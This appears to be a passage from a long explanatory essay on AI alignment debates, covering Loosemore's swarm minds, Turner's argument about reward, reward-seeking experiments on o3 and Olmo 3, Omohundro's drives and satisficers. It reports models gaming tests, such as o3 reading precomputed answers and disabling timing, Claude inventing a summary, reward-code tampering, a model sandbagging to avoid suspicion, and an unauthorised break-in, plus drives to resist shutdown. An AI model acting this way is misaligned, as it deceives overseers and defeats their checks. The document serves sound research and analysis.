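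Designers can build a machine that is uncertain about its goal without making it a swarm. Suppose a logic-based machine considers two readings of "make people happy". The drip is worth 100 on the first reading and −1,000 on the second, which counts only what people would endorse. Asking people what they want is worth 10 on either reading. If the machine gives the first reading a probability of 99%, the drip has an expected value of 99 − 10 = 89, and the machine installs it. If people's protests lower that probability to 90%, the expected value falls to 90 − 100 = −10, and the machine asks instead. So the remedy Loosemore wanted is compatible with explicit goals and utility calculations.

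But the designers have to decide what counts as evidence for each reading. One commenter observed that if a machine can revise its values, the process it uses to revise them becomes its real fixed value. Bensinger argued that programmers cannot simply tell a machine to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them, because they must write that instruction into an early version that does not yet understand it. If their description of good values is slightly wrong, the machine will develop towards the wrong values.

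### A mind with no separate goal system

Loosemore's better answer was that a swarm system does not keep its goals separate from its knowledge. One commenter thought this explained why the two sides kept talking past each other, with each drawing conclusions that followed from its own assumptions about the machine's design. Yudkowsky's defenders assumed that the goal was separate, and asked what would make the machine's knowledge of human happiness affect it. Loosemore assumed there was no such separation, and asked what would prevent that knowledge from having an effect.

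Loosemore expects a system that learns that people hate dopamine drips to automatically become less inclined to install them. This is plausible, and a real alternative to the machines in the stories, but it makes good behaviour more likely, not certain. His only working examples are humans, and another commenter pointed out that some humans kill people who inconvenience them.

The swarm's choice also depends on the weights. If the happiness points in the earlier example counted for four times as much, the drip would score 20 − 9 = 11 and the picnic 8, so the swarm would choose the drip. Loosemore would presumably reply that a real system has millions of constraints, so no single weight could change the outcome. Having many constraints protects against an isolated error, but not against one that affects many weights at once, such as a flaw in the training process.

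One critic compared the swarm to a market economy, in which billions of people each contribute their own constraints and no central component holds a goal. Markets incorporate an enormous amount of context and still sometimes produce results that almost everybody thinks are stupid. Loosemore complained that his opponents had attacked only simplistic machines, and invited them to describe a failure that could get past a massive number of constraints. The market is a reasonable candidate for such a failure, although it is not much like a single mind.

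### Reward as a single controller

Loosemore said that whenever he proposed easy fixes, people changed the scenario so that the machine developed its intelligence through reinforcement learning, with no programmer to add the fix. He argued against this version in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*. He accepted that reward can train small circuits where the signal is clear, but he objected to *global* reinforcement learning, in which reward controls a whole intelligent system.

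He compared it with behaviourism, a school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour mainly by rewards and that psychologists had largely abandoned by the 1960s. Somebody who endures years of poverty at college may eventually get a good job, but a simple reward mechanism could hardly work out which actions over those years led to it. Students also don't solve equations by trying random actions until one feels good. Behaviourists could add memory and planning to their theory, but then those additions, rather than reward, would explain most of the behaviour.

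Loosemore also thought that the computing power required would explode as tasks became harder:

| Task to learn by reinforcement | Computing power, by Loosemore's estimate |
|---|---|
| Balancing a stick | A hobbyist's circuit board |
| Flying a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Getting by in the world as a rat does | More than all the computers on Earth |
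| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies |
| Being as clever as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe |

A reader replied that reinforcement learning does not have to work by random trial. A system can predict future reward by any method and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The Go program AlphaGo had learned to ignore most possible moves.

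The table is out of date, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write complex software, but Loosemore's point about additions holds up better. These models learn from text first, so reward does not have to produce all of their intelligence, and it does not direct a finished model from moment to moment. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that models receive no reward for their scores on METR's tests, but METR still interprets their cheating there as evidence that they learned to cheat in training. A reward signal can therefore influence a system's behaviour without controlling it, so the problem remains even if global control is unrealistic.

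### What language models understand

Language models have no written goal, and their knowledge is spread through a network, so they are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine. They also have much of the common sense he expected of such systems.

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron so literally that it floods the room, as a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett observed that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and he did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at a task like the broom's. GPT-4 could also tell people which outcomes were good or bad almost as reliably as an average person. Barnett argued that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI had suggested, even if getting a machine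 to pursue them was still hard. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made them hard to put into a machine's preferences. One commenter added that a program could just as easily include an instruction to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that this would not solve much. Others answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the decision-making system.

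GPT-4 does weaken Bensinger's point about timing. He assumed that programmers would have to define good values before any machine could understand them, but machines can now understand ordinary instructions well before anyone has built a superintelligence. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not predicted this. Designers often use that understanding to build a recogniser, by turning a language model into a reward model. But this does not ensure that the recogniser uses everything the network has learned. The reward models that Liu and colleagues tested still scored many flawed answers above sound ones.

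### Understanding the task and cheating anyway

METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the running test for the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a function the test needed to time it properly. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered no every time, whereas the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race.

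On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

This closely resembles the combination that Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could tolerate, and it occurred in a network with no separate goal module. However, on other tasks o3 reliably answered that its tricks were what the user wanted, and it may have treated some tests as games in which tricks were allowed. An answer given afterwards also does not prove that the same knowledge was active when o3 planned, although METR found explicit reasoning about cheating in a sample of o3's private reasoning.

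METR knew of only one person who had cheated on its tasks in the way the models did, even though it paid people for high scores. People also rarely used easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Even if human beings are evidence that a distributed mind can be trustworthy, o3's cheating is evidence that a mind can be distributed without being trustworthy.

Loosemore's view also suggests that a model should game its task less when it has more time to consider the context. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. But each model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting, and the two Claude models gamed at least as often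 with no reasoning as at high effort.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that one of the files was empty. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article. It found the loophole by considering more of the context than it needed to.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the later model from the earlier one using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the rise occurred because some of the earlier models were too weak to cheat at the harder tasks. But the later models had probably not become worse at understanding what people wanted.

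Loosemore was right that a literal-minded genie is a poor picture of a machine that learns from a vast amount of context, and that context can restrain a system. Explicit instructions barely affected o3, but in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, telling models not to exploit a particular loophole substantially reduced gaming without eliminating it. However, he was wrong to blame the bad behaviour on rigid logic. Language models still game their tasks even though they are flexible and have learned a great deal about human intentions.

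Something like Loosemore's checking code now exists in models that review other models' work for cheating. METR warns against simply penalising a model whenever the reviewer catches it, because this also rewards cheating that the reviewer misses, and OpenAI has found that such training can produce subtler cheating. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that maximises approval. Loosemore, however, wanted the checking code to make the final decision on plans, which does not in itself train the machine to evade it. METR suggests using the reviewer to find loopholes in the scoring code, then fixing that code instead of penalising the model.

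## Whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward

Whether penalties make a model stop cheating or only hide it better depends partly on what the model has come to want. Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not necessarily make an agent want reward, because reward can change an agent without becoming its goal. Many people had previously reasoned that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward, so a well-trained agent wants it.

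### What the update does

Turner's argument is easiest to follow from the formula behind *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's weights so that actions with better-than-usual results become more likely. After the agent takes action a in situation s, the simplest version changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a given s).

Here π(a given s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward in similar situations, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes the action more likely if R is above the baseline and less likely if R is below it.

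Suppose the household robot either tells a joke at dinner or tidies up. It has one weight for each action, both starting at zero, and picks each action with a probability proportional to e^weight, so it tells jokes half the time. It tells a joke and earns 4 points, which is 2 above the baseline. With η at 0.1, the weight for joking rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the weight for tidying falls by the same amount, which raises the chance of a joke from 50% to about 55%. Holding up a poster might have earned 30 points, but the robot did not try it, so those points do not affect the update.

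Large language models learn in much the same way. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, the Allen Institute for AI rewards its open model Olmo 3 for programs that pass test cases, and the update makes the tokens in those programs more likely. The institute uses a variant of a method whose baseline is the average reward for several answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers pass and earn 1 point each, the baseline is 0.25, so R − b is 0.75 for the answers that pass and −0.25 for those that fail.

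In all these cases, the reward only scales a change to the weights after the action is over. The network does not normally receive the reward as an input.

### Turner's argument

Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought, and the person would gradually care more about reward. But the reward does not create thoughts about reward in someone who was thinking about pizza.

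The same goes for the robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a can. If the robot works out that the button changes its habits, it might consider pressing the button itself. Turner argues that it has a reason not to. All its habits so far concern trash, so it cares about trash, and it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid becoming addicts for the same reason, because they already care about other things, such as their dogs.

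Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the idea, says the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. That would be power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, though it might also worry the trainer.

The first of two common arguments on the other side relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume an agent that explores everything. If they applied to people, and an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, everybody would eventually go there to take it. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so its training will not explore that thoroughly.

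The other argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so presumably for agents that want it. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that. Training that selects for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agent was rewarded for getting coins and learned to run to the right.

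These replies show that wanting reward is not inevitable, but an agent might still learn to want it. Turner accepts this, and expected trained agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as people do. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing.

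### Agents that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which give the agent no predictive model. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and others had objected that planners such as AlphaZero do optimise reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, explores possible continuations of a game and favours the moves with the best predicted result. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and uses a trained network to estimate the result of unfinished games. The value of a win therefore affects its moves during play as well as its weights during training.

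Turner agrees that AIXI, Hutter's ideal planner, would optimise reward, but he does not expect a search that relies on a network to judge positions to do so. He suspects the difference depends mainly on how much of the computation comes from search at run time.

The disagreement is partly about what "reward" means. The critics are right that a trained system can aim at what its designers reward, since AlphaZero tries to reach the positions that its reward function scores highly. But AlphaZero models only the board, not the computer it runs on, so it would never plan to cause a fault that marked every game in its training records as a win. If such a fault occurred, it would keep playing for checkmate until training on those records had changed its network. To want the signal itself, a planner also needs a model of the world that includes the process producing the signal.

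Language models don't fit neatly into either side's argument. Developers train them with policy-gradient methods, so they fall within Turner's restriction, but the models can also compare options in writing before they act. In the policy-gradient formula, that written reasoning is part of the action. If a model writes that the grader probably checks only the format, and then earns full marks, the update makes both that reasoning and the answer more likely.

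### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner originally argued that reward-seeking would have to start early in training to become an agent's main motive, and that an agent at that stage would not know about reward. He thought such an agent was about as likely to tidy up to get reward as to keep a wall blue. By 2025 he no longer endorsed this argument. Language models have read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they may think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

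He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may act it out once they think of themselves as clever AIs. Language models have also turned out to be easy to steer, so anyone who wanted a reward optimiser could probably train one, or ask a model to behave like one.

Turner still holds that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that trained systems will not primarily try to raise their reward signal. Many people thought widespread reward hacking in language models had refuted him. He replies that hardcoding the answers to a unit test is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

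Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study. Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious kinds of gaming, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to code that appeared to calculate its own reward, which it had never been trained to edit. Turner says the model tampered with this code 8 times in about 33,000 trials, but the study reports 45 times in 32,768, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those 45 cases, the model also altered tests that could have exposed the edit.

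Even the higher count is small, and Turner can fairly say that the model showed little interest in its reward. But a model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 attempts, so practice in milder gaming did produce some tampering. We also can't infer from the low rate why the model usually left the code alone. It may not have cared about reward, or it may have thought that editing the code was wrong or would get it into trouble.

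A model's written reasoning does not establish its motive either. Turner points out that a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be talking loosely about doing well, or imitating how AIs reason in stories. It could also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

He has made two predictions. The main one is that nobody will publish a result showing a system that meets all three of these conditions:

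1. When it has to choose between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
2. This behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

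The other prediction allows for such a system but concerns the source of its behaviour. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour does not depend on the model's exposure to writing about AI. They could do this by reproducing the behaviour in a model without that exposure, removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or tracing the behaviour to the training process alone.

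### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because of beliefs about what the grader rewards, is a broader idea than Turner's reward optimisation. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure it. They could not simply tell a model in its prompt what the grader wanted, because models often recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. So the team changed what models believed through further training, in five steps:

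1. They picked a choice that hardly matters, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. They invented one world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and another with the preferences reversed.
3. For each world, a language model wrote about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want but not how AI models respond, so that there is no behaviour to imitate.
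4. They trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and compared their programs.

The *grader gap* is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate of comprehensions when the leadership wants them).

A copy that follows the grader's preference uses comprehensions in the first world and loops in the second, so the gap is positive. The gap is negative if the copy follows the leadership instead, and about zero if it ignores both.

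The opposing preference is important because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, the models drew conclusions about everyone else's. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, on learning that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership supported the law and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might use them after inferring that users like them too.

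To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader or the leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, where the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader. They may be right, but a small gap in the grader's favour is not very strong evidence on its own.

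### Promises at the start and end of training

The team then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used three choices of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, the leadership and a fictional European law, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint. The gaps in the grader's favour grew over the run, clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks and with mixed results on the other two. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

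Because list comprehensions are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but its programming task then turns out to require that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finishing | Difference |
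|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint chose whichever behaviour the grader favoured. In one attempt, it recalled from the documents that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would run unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it much less honest. The documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, and after seeing them the checkpoint mostly kept its promise. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave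 a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader came to guide the model's behaviour, which Turner's original argument gave little reason to expect. It does not show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, where the tendency to cheat was weaker. The large rise in gpt-oss-120b suggests that training it to cheat taught it to care more generally about what graders like, since a narrow cheating habit, such as always skipping the difficult tests, would not affect how it writes lists.

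Some evidence also comes from inside a network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. If thinking about the grader earns extra reward, the policy-gradient update will strengthen that thinking.

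### The attempt on Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that uses automatic checks. Olmo 3 suits the purpose because its developers have published checkpoints from before and after this stage.

The Olmo experiment was much smaller than the original study. It was a project for a training course, while the original used 144 trained copies of o3 checkpoints for the programming-style results alone. Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of those checkpoints, whereas the Olmo project's published materials include adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged. Adapters alone probably do not explain the result, because the original team also used them on gpt-oss-120b and still measured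 large gaps.

The models' training histories may matter more. The o3 run was a large effort by a leading company to improve capabilities, and the grader gap was already smaller in its early checkpoints. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for reward-seeking to develop. Preference training just before RLVR may also have changed its starting point.

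That preference stage does affect a related trait, which is how often a model remarks that it might be in a test. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, Olmo models almost never make such remarks during their initial training on text. The remarks become much more common when the models learn from example answers, collapse during preference training and increase again during RLVR. They roughly doubled between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only by about three extra weeks of RLVR. This shows that RLVR can make Olmo think more about its situation, although noticing a test is not the same as trying to please its grader.

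The Olmo result is therefore a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. But it is only weak evidence against the o3 result, because the two experiments tested different networks after very different amounts of training.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner noted in 2022 that training an agent on a broad range of tasks might encourage reward-seeking. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks can reinforce a habit of thinking about reward, while only the mazes reinforce a trick for solving mazes. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, turns this idea into a toy mathematical model.

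The model sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve thinking about reward and those that do not. Let p be the share that do, g their average score, and l the average score of the rest, which rely on local skill at the task. Leaving out several details, p changes at a rate proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (g − l).

So reward-seeking spreads only while it scores better than local skill, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. If g is 0.8 and l is 0.3, the expression is about 0.005 when p is 1% and 0.125 when p is 50%.

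Both kinds of attempt also improve with practice. When p is 1%, local skill gets 99% of the practice. If local skill catches up before reward-seeking has become common, g − l falls to zero and reward-seeking stops spreading. So in a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts with a big enough lead or improves fast enough to build one.

Adding environments favours reward-seeking over local skills if reward-seeking transfers better between environments. Suppose that an update in one environment strengthens the reward-seeking habit of thinking about graders a tenth as much in every other environment, and that local skills do not transfer at all. With 101 environments and a fixed total amount of training, each local skill gets about 1% of the practice it would have had in a single environment. The reward-seeking habit gets about 1% directly and another 10% from the other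 environments, an 11-to-1 advantage.

In the post's simulations, an agent that starts out with less reward-seeking needs more environments before reward-seeking takes over. The relationship is close to linear on a log-log scale, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

This result depends on assumptions that the post itself describes as unrealistic. For example, the toy model assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not help reward-seeking attempts, but a model that has guessed what the grader wants still has to write the program. One reader objected that the toy model does not account for what it takes to learn a skill. If reward-seeking mostly relies on local skill, an agent may do better to improve that skill and skip the extra thinking.

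Another difficulty is that many useful things transfer between environments, including arithmetic, as one reader noted. Wanting to do what the user asked also transfers, perhaps as well as wanting to please the grader, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Varied training therefore favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but favours it over wanting to do what the user asked only where graders are flawed or where thinking about the grader helps the model work out what a good answer looks like.

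Researchers have to measure these pressures in real training to find out how strong they are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. That agrees with the toy model, and would fit the difference between o3 and Olmo 3 if o3's training was more varied, but neither experiment tested the prediction by changing the variety of the training.

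### Turner's prediction at the end of 2026

None of the 2026 results meets all three conditions in Turner's main prediction.

The condition about choosing reward over the task is not met because the experiments rarely offered that choice. In the promise test, using the forbidden tool both finished the task and satisfied the grader. A shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that comes closer. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the researchers picked that example by hand. Across their tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of cases, well below Turner's 70%.

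The o3 checkpoints come closest to meeting the condition about standard training. Their sensitivity to the grader grew during an ordinary training run meant to make the model more capable. The researchers trained them further on documents, but those documents contained no instructions to maximise reward and no examples of it. Redwood's models are weaker evidence here because Redwood deliberately trained them to cheat.

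The condition about influencing the reward signal fails most clearly. A model that writes comprehensions to please a grader does not change the grader. Some o3 checkpoints read the grading script in up to a third of samples on some tests, but they did not change it. An incident that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos is a better candidate for meeting the condition. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is arguably an attempt to deceive the process that assigns the score, but it is a single incident. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tampered with its reward code, but only about once in 730 attempts and after training designed to encourage gaming.

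The main prediction still stands, and so does the other, which can fail only if the main one does. However, a competent reward-seeker might never falsify Turner's prediction. If it expects a grader to catch any tampering, it will do good work and leave the reward process alone. Turner's conditions would identify it only if it had to choose between the reward and the task and saw a safe way to interfere with the reward process.

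Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, thinks that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and Trait Selection Decomposition, cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that, so Meinke infers that the models were pursuing a high score and worked out that breaking in was a way to get one.

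That goes further than the published measurements, which found strong reward-seeking in one run without safety training and in one model trained to cheat, and none in Olmo 3. The break-in at Hugging Face could also have come from a general habit of getting past whatever blocks a task, which training may often have rewarded, without the models thinking about a grader at all. Giving copies of those models opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards would help to tell the two explanations apart.

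## Whether capable agents must maximise, and designs that do not

An agent that wants reward might still settle for a modest amount of it. The argument about copying the easiest pattern that scores applies only to agents that never settle, so one remedy is to build an agent that does. But some researchers have argued that capable agents become maximisers whatever their original design, and if so, this remedy would not help for long.

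### Omohundro's drives

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, illustrates these tendencies with a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being switched off because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines, acquire resources and protect its goal from change.

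Omohundro's argument depends on self-improvement. If a system can change its own software, any change that makes it better at achieving its goal benefits it for as long as it exists. One such change is to remove behaviour that wastes resources by the system's own standards.

His example of such a habit is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $1 for any move to a city it prefers. It starts in Chicago with $100. It pays $1 to go to New York, $1 to go to Memphis and $1 to return to Chicago, where it has $97 and the same preferences. After 100 moves it is in New York with no money. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*, because somebody who noticed the preferences could sell the agent each move and keep the money.

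A system that examines its own code could look for all its weaknesses, including those that rivals in business or in nature have not found and so cannot exploit. Omohundro concluded that such a system would end up maximising expected utility and would write its utility function down explicitly, even if its designers had left the original goal implicit in a complicated algorithm.

### What the theorems prove

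Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy gets the highest possible utility under a function that rewards exactly what the policy does. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Even the agent going round the three cities could be maximising a utility function that favours round trips. Maximising in this "as if" sense gives the twitching robot no reason to acquire resources or make copies of anything.

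People who find the money-pump argument persuasive reply that training would remove such odd preferences. If trainers score an agent by where it ends up, a policy that wastes money going in circles or one that twitches will do badly. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a fact about how people train agents, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* raises the possibility that this pressure is too weak to matter. The pressure also applies only to things that have preferences, and a network with only habits may have none.

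The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the theorems people cite in this debate don't prove what people think they do. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. This implies nothing about whether anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms. *Dutch book* arguments do concern exploitation, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes two of the axioms.

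One of those two is completeness, which rules out pairs of options that an agent cannot compare. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she ranked them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function represents her preferences.

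She can avoid being exploited by a dealer if she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Otherwise, she might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar worse off. Under the rule, she refuses the second swap and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any preference, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule protects her from every money pump of this kind. It never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her definite preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do later.

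The example shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, although some readers thought Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. It does not show that such an agent is safe, because a machine might be unable to compare smiles with symphonies and still always prefer more printed smiles to fewer.

In an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that these weaknesses would do much harm in practice. He writes that charisma and energy seem to matter far more to success than being impossible to money-pump, so someone who wants to win more often might gain more from exercise than from removing these weaknesses.

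### Pressure from customers and rivals

Commercial demand is a better reason to expect maximisers. People will pay for agents that get results, and some of the results they want take years. An agent that is willing to break the law may make more money than a rival company's agent that refuses to, wherever it can avoid being punished. Carlsmith takes the argument from commercial demand more seriously than any other argument for expecting AI systems with long-term goals.

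He also thinks it supports less than people often suppose. A company may want high profits over ten years, but there is no obvious market for an agent that tries to optimise every galaxy for the rest of time. An agent might also pursue a ten-year goal only because someone told it to, while another copy of the same system follows different instructions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could acquire an open-ended goal by accident. If it has a huge mix of preferences, at least one of them is likely to be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI can always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting more resources is not enough to make the AI try to seize them. Suppose success would be worth 5 points to it, failure would cost 50, the chance of failure is 30%, and it dislikes seizing things by 20 points. The attempt is then worth

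0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 50 − 20 = −31.5.

If the AI were certain to succeed and did not mind seizing things, the attempt would be worth 5. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. That may be true of an AI vastly more capable than everyone else, but it is a poor assumption for the less powerful systems that will come first.

Competition therefore makes strong optimisers likely in some jobs, though not inevitable. It also means a safer design must be useful enough for people to choose it.

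### Satisficers

A *satisficer* (the economist Herbert Simon's term) accepts any option that is good enough, which drops the assumption that the agent is a maximiser. Even if scores add up over instances, as the copying argument's first premise requires, a satisficer has no reason to go on once a plan reaches its threshold. It can also accept a 95% chance of success, so it need not keep checking its work, unlike the agent that can never be sure it has made ten paperclips.

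However, a satisficer has no preference among the plans that meet its threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 points, the household robot rejects tidying up but accepts either the joke or the poster, whichever it finds first. A plan to build a maximiser and give it the job would also pass. Even a modest goal may be too ambitious, since an agent that aims to make only a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with people who want to stop it.

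The agent loses a lot of performance if the threshold is low, but a high threshold rules out every plan except the extreme ones that the designers wanted to avoid.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* as a more careful alternative to a maximiser. It starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the ones people would take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the contrasting example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

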